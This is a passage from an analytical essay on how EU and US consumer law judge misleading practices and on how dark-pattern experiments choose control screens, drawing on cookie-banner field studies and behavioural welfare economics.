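On the loans themselves, the CJEU held that offering the two products together is not always unfair. The practice is not on the blacklist, and framing does not in itself involve the pressure that undue influence requires. The practice might still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they could not get the loan on its own. The judges mentioned the applicants' need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the simultaneous offer and the short time for accepting it, and left the assessment to the Italian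 courts.

They also held that an authority can't impose a cooling-off period as a general precaution. It can require a trader to provide one if it has found the trader's practice unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

### How much did the ruling change?

Commentators disagree about this, though less than their headlines suggest. *Balancing Rationality and Reality*, published by GALA, an association of advertising lawyers, concludes that the judgment prepares the way for closer scrutiny of marketing but does not revolutionise consumer law. Hinrichs and De Hert call it "a very cautious adaptation". They consider it new because the CJEU accepted that biases in general are relevant, having previously dealt with inattention in particular fields such as trade marks and food.

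Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, welcomes the CJEU's decision to allow for cognitive biases but objects to how it did so. The judgment refers to "constraints", gives cognitive biases as one example, and does not explain what else counts. *Who is the average consumer?* is less critical of this, and points out that social circumstances affect choices too. A person who needs a loan by Friday may accept a bad insurance policy without making any error of reasoning.

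Those who see little change have the better argument about the definition, since the CJEU had never committed itself to a perfectly rational consumer. The ruling matters more to a regulator, which can now rely on behavioural evidence without first arguing that the average consumer can have biases. But a laboratory study showing that framing affects people in general would not be enough to condemn a particular bank. The regulator would have to connect the bias to that bank's forms, customers and sales process.

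It is unclear what kind of evidence would "duly establish" the connection, and Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to reach different answers. *Who is the average consumer?* casts doubt on whether better evidence could settle the matter, because deciding how careful a consumer should be partly means deciding how much protection people deserve. For example, an experiment that shows how many borrowers believed the insurance was compulsory can't determine whether they should have read page nine.

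### Groups with their own average member

The Directive already allows two departures from the general average consumer. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5(2) makes the average member of that group the reference person. An advert in a magazine for retired engineers therefore counts as misleading only if it would mislead the average retired engineer.

Article 5(3) can apply even when a trader aimed a practice at everyone. The practice must be likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader must have been reasonably able to foresee this. Suppose a company sends every household an advert that looks like an unpaid bill. Most people throw it away, but many people with dementia pay. The advert has no effect if the yardstick is the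 general population's typical reaction, but it changes a decision if the yardstick is the average member of the vulnerable group. The comparison condition is the same in both assessments: an advert that looks like an advert.

The Digital Fairness Act proposal would change who qualifies as a vulnerable consumer. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new Article 5(3) would replace infirmity with disability, keep age and credulity, and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That phrase comes from the current rules on aggressive practices, where it applies to misfortunes that the trader knows about and exploits.

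This would mean that anyone could become vulnerable. A widow arranging a funeral could qualify for a few weeks, although her age and health would not have put her in a protected group before. But the words "of such gravity" keep the exception narrow. Being tired, bored or short of money at the end of the month would probably not be enough, though people do a lot of online shopping in those conditions.

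Consumer organisations had asked for a bigger change. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist published in March 2026 by the European consumer federation BEUC, calls for a definition of the average consumer that reflects "all consumers' potential vulnerability online". BEUC points out that companies collect and trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior", and can use them to target individual weaknesses. If a company with enough data can find a weakness in nearly anyone, it makes little sense to treat vulnerability as an exception.

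Hinrichs and De Hert describe a similar argument among scholars, some of whom regard vulnerability as a universal condition that online interfaces can detect, amplify or even create. But a judge would still have to predict how the average consumer reacts to a particular screen, and knowing that everyone is potentially vulnerable doesn't help much with that. BEUC's accompanying proposal might do more in practice. It would require a business to prove it had complied with the law once consumers had signalled possible misconduct.

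### A pitch built for one person

A message designed for a single person may not affect the average consumer. Suppose the laptop shop's AI assistant has ten ways to sell the warranty, each of which exaggerates a different risk. For example, it warns parents about spilled juice and freelancers about lost working days. Each pitch works on a different tenth of the shoppers and on nobody else, and no shopper would buy the warranty without a pitch.

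If the assistant uses one pitch on all 100 shoppers, it sells 10 warranties. If it gives each shopper the pitch that works on them, it sells 100. A judge who considers each of the ten pitches separately, asking how the typical shopper would respond, will conclude that she would refuse. All ten pitches therefore pass the test, even though the assistant changed all 100 shoppers' decisions.

We can write this in the notation used earlier for individual choices. Let Yᵢ(m) be 1 if shopper i buys after hearing pitch m and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same shopper's choice without a pitch. For each of the ten pitches, the average of Yᵢ(m) − Yᵢ(0) over all shoppers is 0.1. If mᵢ is the pitch that the assistant picks for shopper i, the average of Yᵢ(mᵢ) − Yᵢ(0) is 1. The first average is lower because it uses the same pitch for every shopper, while personalisation chooses a pitch for each one.

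Real pitches would never sort people this neatly, but the problem arises whenever a trader can predict who will respond to which pitch.

One reply is that the law can already narrow the test. If the assistant directs the juice pitch at parents, Article 5(2) makes the average parent the reference person, and the average parent buys the juice. This works well when a company divides its customers into segments, because an authority can demand the records that show them. It works less well when an assistant composes a pitch on the spot from what one shopper has just told it. The narrowest group then contains only that shopper, so the court has to work out what she would have done, which is the inquiry that the notional consumer was supposed to avoid.

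Another possible reply is to treat the whole system of choosing pitches as the commercial practice. The Directive's definition of a practice includes a trader's conduct as well as individual statements. The judge would then imagine an average consumer who talks to the assistant and receives whichever pitch suits her, and in the example that consumer buys. It is uncertain whether the CJEU would accept this, but it keeps the average consumer as the legal yardstick and tests the system the trader built.

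In a May 2026 policy brief, John Albert, Marijn Sax and Natali Helberger instead proposed treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence. That would address the half of the general prohibition that concerns the trader's conduct. Unless legislators also changed the other half, an authority would still have to show a likely effect on the average consumer or the average member of a group.

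Businesses and their advisers generally prefer to keep the current benchmark. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* warns of the risks of changing a well-established definition, and suggests that consumer education and closing the gaps between national laws could bring more immediate benefits. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argues that broad new rules on vulnerability would overlap with existing ones and add to fragmentation when the EU wants simpler law. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) also sees no need for a fundamental revision, though it suggests writing the recent case law into the legislation.

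The case for legal certainty is strong when a trader addresses the public at large. A company printing a leaflet can't know that one reader has just been bereaved and another is unusually credulous. If the law judged the leaflet by each reader's own reaction, even a careful company couldn't be sure it was lawful. The case is much weaker when the trader uses a profile of the person to choose the message. Osborne Clarke itself notes that traders can now detect grief or financial stress and tailor their practices accordingly. A company that can do this can't easily claim that it could not foresee the effect.

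The Digital Fairness Act proposal directly addresses parts of the problem. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive categories of personal data. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalised pricing for minors and vulnerable consumers, again only where the trader has reasonable certainty. Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include that ban.

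### The reasonable consumer in the United States

American law also uses a hypothetical person, but it gives more weight to how many real consumers are misled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, set out its test in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about a product.

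The reasonable consumer is not necessarily the typical one. An advert can have several reasonable interpretations, and the seller is responsible for a false one even if most people understand the advert correctly. Misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. But sellers do not have to correct every misunderstanding, such as the Policy Statement's example of people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

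The Policy Statement does not give a percentage for "significant minority". In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advert had misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. By that standard, each of the assistant's ten pitches might be found deceptive even if a judge examined it separately, provided the one shopper in ten it misled was acting reasonably. When a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC narrows the test to a reasonable member of that group, much as Article 5(2) does.

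The comparison with another choice is part of the materiality requirement. According to the Policy Statement, if a practice is material, "consumers are likely to have chosen differently but for the deception". The baseline is therefore a market without the deception, but, as in Europe, it is unclear whether the seller would have told the truth or kept quiet. The FTC often doesn't have to prove that choices would have differed, because it presumes that certain claims are material, including express claims and claims about health or safety.

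### Subtracting the control group

Counting misled consumers requires a survey, which raises a problem that judging by a notional consumer avoids. Some people give the wrong answer even when the advert hasn't misled them, perhaps because they guessed, misread the question or already believed the false claim. Researchers therefore put the same question to a control group that has not seen the disputed claim, and subtract its rate of wrong answers from the rate in the group that has seen it.

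A federal court in New York decided one example, *McNeil-PPC v. Pfizer*, in 2005. Pfizer's commercials for Listerine mouthwash claimed that clinical studies had proved it as effective as floss against plaque and gingivitis. McNeil-PPC, which sold dental floss, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. It complained, among other things, that the commercials implied that people could use Listerine instead of flossing.

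McNeil's expert showed the first commercial to one group, and 50% took away the message that Listerine could replace floss. A second group saw a revised version, and 45% took away the same message. A control group saw neither, and 19% of its members already believed it.

| Commercial | Took away the message | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 19% | 31 points |
| Revised | 45% | 19% | 26 points |

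The expert attributed the differences of 31 and 26 percentage points to the commercials. The judge ordered Pfizer to stop making the claim while the case continued. Without the control group, the original commercial's measured effect would have included another 19 points of belief that probably existed before respondents saw the commercial.

The result of the subtraction depends on what the control group sees. Here it saw no advert, so the 31 points include the effect of everything in the commercial, from the disputed claim to the pictures and the tone of voice. To isolate the claim about floss, the expert could have shown the control group the same commercial with that claim removed. The reference group would still have been ordinary consumers, but the difference might have been smaller than 31 points.

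The survey also measured what people believed, not what they chose. A viewer might conclude that Listerine can replace floss but keep flossing out of habit, or might never have flossed. Materiality is supposed to link belief to choice, but the expert's figures don't show how many people would have bought less floss.

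## What do dark-pattern experiments treat as the undisturbed choice?

Dark-pattern experiments subtract a control group's results, as the Listerine survey did, but they mostly measure what people click rather than what they believe. Researchers randomly assign people to a screen with the suspected dark pattern or to a control screen without it, and the difference in acceptance rates is the estimated effect.

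Dark-pattern experiments treat what people choose on the control screen as the undisturbed choice. But someone designed that screen too, and random assignment doesn't make it neutral, so the experiments measure the effect of replacing one design with another.

### An identity-theft plan nobody had asked for

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, on a representative sample of just under 2,000 American adults. After asking some questions about privacy, they told participants they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan. It would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants learned only afterwards that the plan was invented.

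The control screen had two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", and one click on either was final. In the mild condition, the buttons were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who clicked "Other options" had to either accept or state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and those who refused then had to give a reason. The aggressive condition added several screens of information about identity theft, with a timer that kept people from skipping ahead, and a confusing final question about whether they really wanted to decline.

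About 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% in the mild condition and 42% in the aggressive one, so the estimated effects are 15 and 31 percentage points. Even if everyone who would have accepted on the control screen also accepted in the aggressive condition, they would account for only 11 of the 42 percentage points. So at least about three-quarters of those who accepted in the aggressive condition would have declined on the control screen. More people quit the survey in the aggressive condition, and counting them as refusals would lower the 42% somewhat, but it would stay well above 11%.

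Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated ones, though it isn't clear how general this is. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that people in all groups were susceptible, and found only weak evidence that education, age or income made much difference.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, with almost 4,000 people, tested dark patterns separately. Hiding information in small print and asking trick questions each roughly doubled acceptance, and making it harder to refuse also increased it. Loaded language and claims about how many others had signed up increased acceptance moderately. Messages urging people to act immediately did not increase it.

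In the first experiment, even the control group was told that it was already enrolled. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, give this as a reason why the results are hard to generalise. Some of the 11% who accepted may have done so because the decision seemed to have been made for them. If the control group had only seen an advert for the plan, fewer people might have signed up, and the estimated effects would have been larger. Luguri and Strahilevitz's control is good for isolating the effect of the buttons and extra screens, but it is a poor guide to how many Americans would buy such a plan if left alone.

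### Removing the trick or removing the offer

A control screen can also remove too much. For *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping*, Voigt, Schlögl and Groth (2021) built two versions of a fictional clothes shop and asked 204 people to buy a hoodie, 134 in the "dark" shop and 70 in the "clean" one.

The dark shop had a cookie banner that pushed visitors to accept tracking, pop-ups on every product page and another that urged customers to "be cool" and visit an Instagram page. It also slipped a €1 vinyl record into the basket and asked customers to tick a box if they did *not* want marketing emails. The clean shop's banner did not push visitors to accept tracking. The shop had no pop-ups, did not add the record to the basket and asked customers to tick the box if they wanted the emails.

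In the dark shop, 38 of the 134 customers bought the record that the shop had added to their baskets. The clean shop never added it, so comparing the two shops in effect treats all 38 purchases as ones that would not have happened undisturbed. That is probably close to true for people who came for a hoodie, but a control shop that showed the record next to an "add to basket" button would have measured how many customers buy it by choice.

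The newsletter comparison does not isolate the effect of the confusing wording, because the two shops also had opposite defaults. Subscriptions were 12% higher in the dark shop, which Voigt and colleagues attribute to the double negative. But a customer who ignored the box got the newsletter in the dark shop and not in the clean shop, however well she understood the wording. To isolate the wording, the control shop would have needed the same default in plain language, such as "We will email you offers unless you tick this box".

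Voigt and colleagues were mainly interested in how customers felt. Average annoyance was 3.4 out of 5 in the dark shop and 2.3 in the clean one, and trust in the brand was slightly lower in the dark shop. Participants rated their trust after being introduced to dark patterns and rating how annoying each one had been, which may itself have lowered the dark shop's trust scores.

### A plain banner among seven others

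Many experiments use cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website track them. Graßl and colleagues showed 228 people in the UK eight invented news sites, supposedly to get their first impressions of the design. Each site's banner had a different combination of three dark patterns: preselecting "Agree", highlighting it in blue, and replacing "Do Not Agree" with "Manage options", which added a step to refusing. The control was the banner with none of the three.

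People agreed to the banners 93.8% of the time, and only 4% ever varied their answer. The dark patterns had no clear effect, probably because hardly anyone was left to persuade. The banners mentioned no benefit from agreeing, and in 40% of cases people said they had not read the text at all.

The researchers then reversed the three patterns so that they favoured refusal, and called them "bright patterns". Among 255 new participants, agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36% varied their answer. Preselecting refusal doubled the odds of refusing, and obstructing agreement multiplied them by about two and a half. Highlighting refusal made no notable difference.

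Those odds are too small to explain the whole fall in agreement. If 93% of people had still agreed to the plain banner, the reported effects would have reduced agreement to about 70% on a banner with both effective patterns, and by less on the others, so the average could not have been 53%. People probably agreed less often to the plain banner as well, although its design had not changed. The most likely reason is that the bright patterns on the other sites broke the habit of clicking "Agree". The undisturbed choice in this experiment seems to have depended on which other banners people saw.

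Habit is a more general problem. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning that people have learned to click "accept" because so many banners offer no real choice, so acceptance rates are a weaker measure of a design's effect. It adds that participants may agree because they trust the researchers to protect their data.

### Counting designs instead of choices

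Some of the most widely cited figures on dark patterns come from studies that had no users and therefore no control screen. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) sent an automated browser to about 11,000 shopping websites, where it put products in the basket and went to the checkout. They grouped the text it collected, searched the groups for dark patterns, and found 1,818 instances on about 11% of the sites. This is a minimum, since the software examined only text on a sample of pages.

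The figure of 1,818 is a count of designs and doesn't measure how many decisions they affected. A misleading countdown adds the same amount to it whether the site has ten visitors a day or a million. The count also includes designs whether or not they work. Luguri and Strahilevitz found no effect from "act now" messages, but a crawl counts them just as it counts hidden charges. Other experiments have found that countdown timers and low-stock warnings do increase purchases, so the effect probably depends on the setting, and a crawl can't measure that effect.

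The baseline is in the definitions used to decide which designs count as dark patterns. Mathur and colleagues define dark patterns as designs that lead users to decisions they might not make "if fully informed and capable of selecting alternatives". The baseline here is the choice an informed user would make with more options available. Elsewhere they describe users buying or disclosing more "than they would otherwise", which sounds more like an undisturbed choice.

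Their taxonomy has five characteristics, each of which implies a different comparison:

| Characteristic | What the design does | Implied comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Makes some options harder to choose than others | A screen that treats the options equally |
| Covert | Steers users without their noticing | The same screen, with its effect made plain |
| Deceptive | Creates false beliefs | A truthful screen |
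| Hides information | Obscures or delays necessary facts | A screen that shows them in time |
| Restrictive | Limits the options | A screen with more options |

An experimenter could turn each row into a control screen, but a single pattern may need several control screens. For example, a checkout that reveals a fee at the last moment hides information, and it is also deceptive if it calls the earlier price "the total". Correcting only the label would still leave the fee hidden until the last moment.

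An experiment can also avoid the need for a control screen by giving participants a goal and using that as the baseline. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) inserted dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites and assigned tasks to 29 people and five AI agents that can operate a browser. If the task is to order a pizza and the person or agent clicks a planted advert disguised as the "start" button, that counts as a failure. Both people and agents avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but they avoided shaming messages and fake social proof more than 85% of the time. This baseline works well for agents, which are supposed to follow instructions, but less well for ordinary shoppers, who rarely arrive with written instructions and can change their minds without failing at anything.

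### A field experiment with six banners

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports the most useful recent experiment for comparing baselines. In it, 563 people in the US agreed to install a browser extension that displayed the researchers' own cookie banners, replacing the website's banner if it had one. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. Whenever the extension showed a banner on a new site, it picked one of six designs at random. It also tried to pass each choice on to the site, so clicking "reject" could have real consequences.

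The control banner had three equally prominent buttons, in the order "cookie settings", "accept all" and "reject all". During ordinary browsing, 61% of people who saw it accepted all cookies, 14% rejected them and 22% closed the banner without choosing. A banner that hid "reject all" behind the settings button reduced rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. A banner that hid "accept all" instead reduced acceptances by 43 points. Changing the order or greying out buttons had much smaller effects.

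Giving the options equal emphasis on the control banner doesn't ensure that people make an informed choice. Most US sites treat closing the banner as acceptance, but 52% of participants thought it meant rejection. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at the Federal Trade Commission, asked whether the acceptance rate was too high given what people say in privacy surveys, and whether people accepted because they feared the site would otherwise work badly. If so, a banner that explained what rejecting cookies does might produce a quite different baseline.

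Consent rates also vary among plain banners, so no single figure from these studies should be treated as the undisturbed rate. Farronato and colleagues cite earlier laboratory studies in which 77% and 83% of participants accepted all cookies on banners without nudges. In *Digital Nudging and Cookie Rejection*, Congiu, Moscati and Scacchi (2024) found that 27% rejected cookies on such a banner, almost double the 14% in the American field experiment. Layout can't explain all of this variation, because the participants, sites and wording also differed.

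### Is any control screen neutral?

Companies accused of using dark patterns can object that every screen has some order, default and wording. Even the position of a notice matters. In an experiment with 14,135 visitors to a German online shop, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) found that people were more likely to respond to a consent notice in the lower left of the screen. If every screen influences people's choices, the control screen does too, and the measured "distortion" is just the difference between two influences.

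To see how far this objection goes, suppose the shop sells the laptop warranty on a checkout page. Of 100 shoppers, 22 would buy it on any reasonable version of the page, and 54 would refuse it on any version. The other 24 don't much care. They leave a tick-box as they find it. If they have to press "Yes" or "No" before continuing, 4 say yes, 12 say no, and 8 press whichever button comes first.

| Checkout page | Buyers | Extra buyers if the shop switches to a pre-ticked box |
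|---|---|---|
| Empty tick-box | 22 | 24 |
| Two buttons, "No" first | 26 | 20 |
| Two buttons, "Yes" first | 34 | 12 |
| Pre-ticked box | 46 | – |

The objection is correct about the 24 shoppers who don't much care. Their choice depends on the page, and no better control would reveal what they would have chosen on a page without a design. But the other 76 choose the same thing on all four pages, so the objection makes no difference for them.

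The choice of control affects the size of the effect more than its direction. Shoppers buy more warranties with the pre-ticked box than with any of the three alternatives, so the shop can't dismiss the effect as a product of the control. But the estimate ranges from 12 to 24 depending on the control, and a shop that could choose would use the page that lists "Yes" first because it gives the lowest estimate.

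One option for researchers and regulators is to require equal prominence, so that each answer has a button of the same size and colour and takes the same number of clicks. This removes obvious asymmetries and is easy to check. But one button must still come first, and a sentence above them can still mislead. The requirement may also target the wrong features. In the field experiment, greying out the other buttons had no detectable effect beyond that of putting "accept all" at the top, whereas hiding a button had a large effect.

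Randomising which button comes first keeps the order from favouring either answer across the control group. If half the group sees "Yes" first and half sees "No" first, the shop sells an average of 30 warranties per 100 shoppers, and the pre-ticked box adds 16. But the order still influences the 8 shoppers who press whichever button comes first, so the 30 is an average of two influences, not a measurement of what people do without any. Randomising also works best when there are few possibilities. Two buttons have only two orders, but nobody can list every way to describe a warranty.

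A forced active choice removes the default, because people can't continue until they answer. This helps when the dispute is about a default, as with the pre-ticked box. But it also requires an answer from people who would have ignored the question and may have no opinion. In the field experiment, 22% closed the control banner during ordinary browsing. Without a close button, some of them would presumably have clicked whatever got rid of the banner fastest. Graßl and colleagues' plain banner had no preselected answer and blocked the page until people chose, but this did not make them think about the choice.

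### How much the control changes the estimate

The remaining option is to use several controls and report how the estimate varies. Farronato and colleagues' published results allow this, because all six banners ran in the same experiment. The banner of interest is the one that hides "reject all", leaving "accept all" at the top and the settings button below it. Subtracting the estimates for the other banners from the estimate for this one gives its effect against four different controls, in percentage points during ordinary browsing:

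| Control banner, from top to bottom | Effect on accepting all | Effect on accepting all or closing | Effect on rejecting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, accept, reject | +5.4 | +7.3 | −9.4 |
| Accept, reject, settings | +1.6 | +7.6 | −9.3 |
| Reject, accept, settings | +5.0 | +9.2 | −11.4 |
| Reject, settings | +48.1 | +19.8 | −18.0 |

The top three controls all give every option equal emphasis, and each could arguably be called neutral. Yet the effect on acceptance is more than three times as large when measured against the top control as against the second. The estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so chance alone would often move them by that much, and the true effect behind the 1.6-point estimate may be zero.

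This worry applies in practice, because the researchers changed their control. The team's preregistration, *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition* (Fradkin, 2024), specified a control banner listing accept, reject and settings, in that order, and called it "relatively 'neutral'". The published paper instead uses a banner that lists settings first, then accept and reject. The team explains in a footnote that it switched to a design without nudges. There is a reasonable case for the switch, since putting "accept all" at the top is itself a nudge, but it also raised the headline effect on acceptance from 1.6 to 5.4 points.

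The effect on rejection barely changed, from 9.3 to 9.4 points. The two controls differ mainly in how many people accept and how many close the banner. With "accept all" at the top, some people press it instead of closing the banner. On most US sites both actions lead to tracking, and if we count them together, the estimates are 7.3 and 7.6. So the choice of control matters less when the outcome is whether the site can track the visitor rather than which button the visitor pressed.

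A range also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which controls belong in it. The bottom row compares a banner that hides "reject all" with one that hides "accept all". Including it widens the range for acceptance from 1.6–5.4 to 1.6–48.1. Few people would call the second banner neutral, but excluding it requires a rule, such as that a control must offer both answers at the same number of clicks. That rule is a judgment about how companies should treat people, and we can't derive it from the data or from common practice. Farronato and colleagues report that 78.5% of cookie banners obstruct some choice, so using the usual banner as the control would make a dark pattern the baseline.

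The natural control depends on the accusation. If a regulator says that a company hid the "reject" button, the natural control is the same banner with that button restored and nothing else changed, which fits the EU court's phrase about the absence of the practice. The field experiment's team originally registered this control, a banner with accept, reject and settings options. Compared with that banner, hiding the button reduced rejections by about nine percentage points and had little or no detectable effect on clicks on "accept all". The same banner would be useless as a control if the complaint were that "accept all" comes first, because it also puts "accept all" first.

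## How can researchers find out what an informed person would choose?

Researchers can find out what people do without a dark pattern by showing them a screen without it. But no screen can guarantee that people are informed, because a shopper who sees the facts about laptop repairs may skim them, misunderstand them or think about something else.

Most methods for estimating an informed choice come from behavioural welfare economics, which tries to work out what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent or mistaken. Behavioural welfare economists trust only some choices to reveal people's preferences, whereas economists traditionally trusted choices in general. Their methods differ mainly in whose choices they rely on: people who have just learned the facts, experts, people who aren't swayed by how the options are presented, or people looking back on what they did.

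### Informing a random group

The most direct method is to inform a randomly chosen group and compare its choices with those of a group that did not get the information. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this to find out why so many Americans still bought incandescent light bulbs, even though compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity and saved about $40 each over their lifetime. Buyers may have disliked the fluorescent bulbs, or they may not have known or thought about the running costs.

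In an online experiment with a nationally representative panel, people first chose between two kinds of light bulb at a series of prices. A random group then learned about energy costs, and everyone chose again. Researchers could therefore compare what each person in that group chose before and after getting the information. The group that did not get the information shows how much answers change just because people choose twice.

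The information raised the fluorescent bulbs' market share by about 12 percentage points at normal prices. It also raised the amount people would pay for one by an average of $2.30, a large increase for packages that cost about $4. But even after learning what incandescent bulbs cost to run, many people still preferred them and would pay substantially more for them. A baseline that assumed every informed buyer would choose the bulb that was cheaper to run would have been badly wrong.

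Allcott and Taubinsky treat the second choice as the informed one by assuming that the information was a "pure nudge". This means that it informed everyone who had been uninformed, drew their full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. It would be false if some people didn't take the information in, or if others switched bulbs because they guessed the researchers wanted them to.

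They also ran an experiment in a large home improvement store, where the information had no statistically significant effect. The data made an increase of more than about 5 points unlikely. Shoppers may already have been able to see information about energy use in the store, so that their usual choices were close to informed ones. Or they may not have taken in the message among everything else there, in which case their informed choices could still be quite different from their usual ones. Sales figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

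People can also know a fact and not use it. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) studied a Californian supermarket that, like most American shops, left sales tax (7.375%) off its price labels and added it at the till. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags showing the tax-inclusive price to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. Sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with untagged products in the same aisle and toiletries in two similar stores.

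The shoppers knew about the tax but seem to have ignored it when they chose. In a separate survey, the typical shopper correctly identified whether seven out of eight products were taxed. For these kinds of products, a 1% price rise usually reduces sales by 1% to 1.5%, so a rise equal to the tax would reduce them by 7% to 11%. An 8% fall therefore suggests that shoppers normally disregard most or all of the tax.

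Chetty and colleagues treat choices made with the full price on display as reflecting what people want. That is plausible for a tax, though the evidence is weaker than in the light bulb study because they changed the tags in only one store and didn't randomly assign shoppers. They acknowledge that the 750 new tags might have discouraged people from shopping in that aisle. To check, they looked at beer sales across American states over three decades and found that taxes included in the displayed price reduced consumption far more than taxes added at the till.

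### Watching what pharmacists buy

If informing people is difficult, researchers can look for people who already know the facts. In 2013, a packet of 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 at an American pharmacy chain, and the chain's own brand cost $1.99 for the same dose of the same active ingredient. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) used the shopping records of American households to see who paid the higher price. National brands made up 26% of the average household's purchases of headache remedies and 9% of pharmacists' purchases.

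Income and shopping habits explain little of this gap. After adjusting for income, other demographic factors, and where and when people shopped, pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand. The gap seems to come from knowledge, since occupation made almost no difference among shoppers who could name the active ingredients and thought own brands were just as safe.

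The method assumes that experts and other shoppers would get the same benefit from each product, so that everyone would be better off choosing brands as an expert does. This is reasonable for aspirin, though not certain. If believing in Bayer makes it work better on a headache, a shopper who learns that other aspirin is equivalent may get less relief from it. Bronnenberg and colleagues list this among their caveats.

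The assumption is much less safe for a laptop warranty. A computer repairer knows how often laptops fail, but she can also fix her own, so she has less use for a warranty than an accountant who knows just as much about failure rates. If researchers use her choice to estimate what a less informed accountant would choose with her knowledge, any difference between her choice and the accountant's actual choice could come from her knowledge or from her ability to repair laptops.

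Experts sometimes make much the same choices as everyone else. Chefs bought more own-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people did, but across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. If chefs are a good guide to informed choice, most people who pay extra for a familiar brand of food are not making a mistake.

### Keeping the choices that don't change

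Researchers can also vary how they present a decision and trust only the choices that stay the same. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, rank one option above another if, roughly, a person never chooses the second when the first is available. Their rule ranks fruit above cake if she takes fruit wherever a cafeteria puts them, but gives no ranking if she takes whichever is at the front.

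This leaves many options unranked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports that Bernheim and Rangel suggest ranking more of them by discarding "suspect" choices, which people made when they couldn't properly attend to or process the information.

The rule also requires knowing what the same person does under several presentations, and most experiments show each person only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to deal with this problem. In the experiment with the invented identity-theft plan, 41.9% of people accepted under the aggressive design and 11.3% on the plain screen. If the aggressive design only ever pushes people towards accepting, the 11.3% who accept on the plain screen would also accept under the aggressive design, and the 58.1% who refuse under the aggressive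 design would also refuse on the plain screen. The other 30.6% would accept only under the aggressive design.

| | Would refuse on the plain screen | Would accept on the plain screen |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse under pressure | 58.1% | 0% |
| Would accept under pressure | 30.6% | 11.3% |

Consistent choosers make up 11.3 + 58.1 = 69.4% of people, and 11.3/69.4, or about 16%, of them prefer the plan. In general, if a share p accepts on the plain screen and a share q accepts under pressure, then p/(p + 1 − q) of consistent choosers prefer the offer. Researchers can calculate this without knowing which individuals are consistent.

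Besides the one-way push, the formula needs three assumptions. First, who sees which screen must be random. Second, the screen must affect what people choose but not which option suits them. Someone who picks ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter, for example, isn't being swayed by presentation, because the season gives her a reason to switch. Third, people who would choose the same thing on both screens must prefer it.

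The last assumption is a weak point if the aim is to find an informed choice. Someone who greatly overestimates the risk of identity theft might accept the plan on any screen, and the formula would count her as preferring it. Goldin and Reck say their method removes only mistakes caused by the presentation being varied. So the 16% measures what people choose when the screen doesn't sway them, and those people may know no more about identity theft than anyone else. To estimate an informed choice, researchers would have to inform people first and then vary the screen.

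The calculation also doesn't show what the other 30.6% prefer. If none of them want the plan, 11.3% of the whole population does, and if all of them want it, 41.9% does. We can assume that 16% of them want it too only if giving in to pressure is unrelated to wanting the plan. People who don't much mind either way are probably the easiest to pressure. Others may have accepted because they learned something useful from the aggressive design's extra screens.

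The range is wider if pressure makes some people refuse a plan they would otherwise accept. In the most extreme case, nobody would accept on both the plain screen and the pressured one. Then 53.2% of people would be inconsistent, accepting on one screen and refusing on the other, and the data can't show whether all of them want the plan or none do. A majority could want the plan even though most people refuse it on each screen. This case is far-fetched, but if even a few people react against pressure, the 16% is an overestimate.

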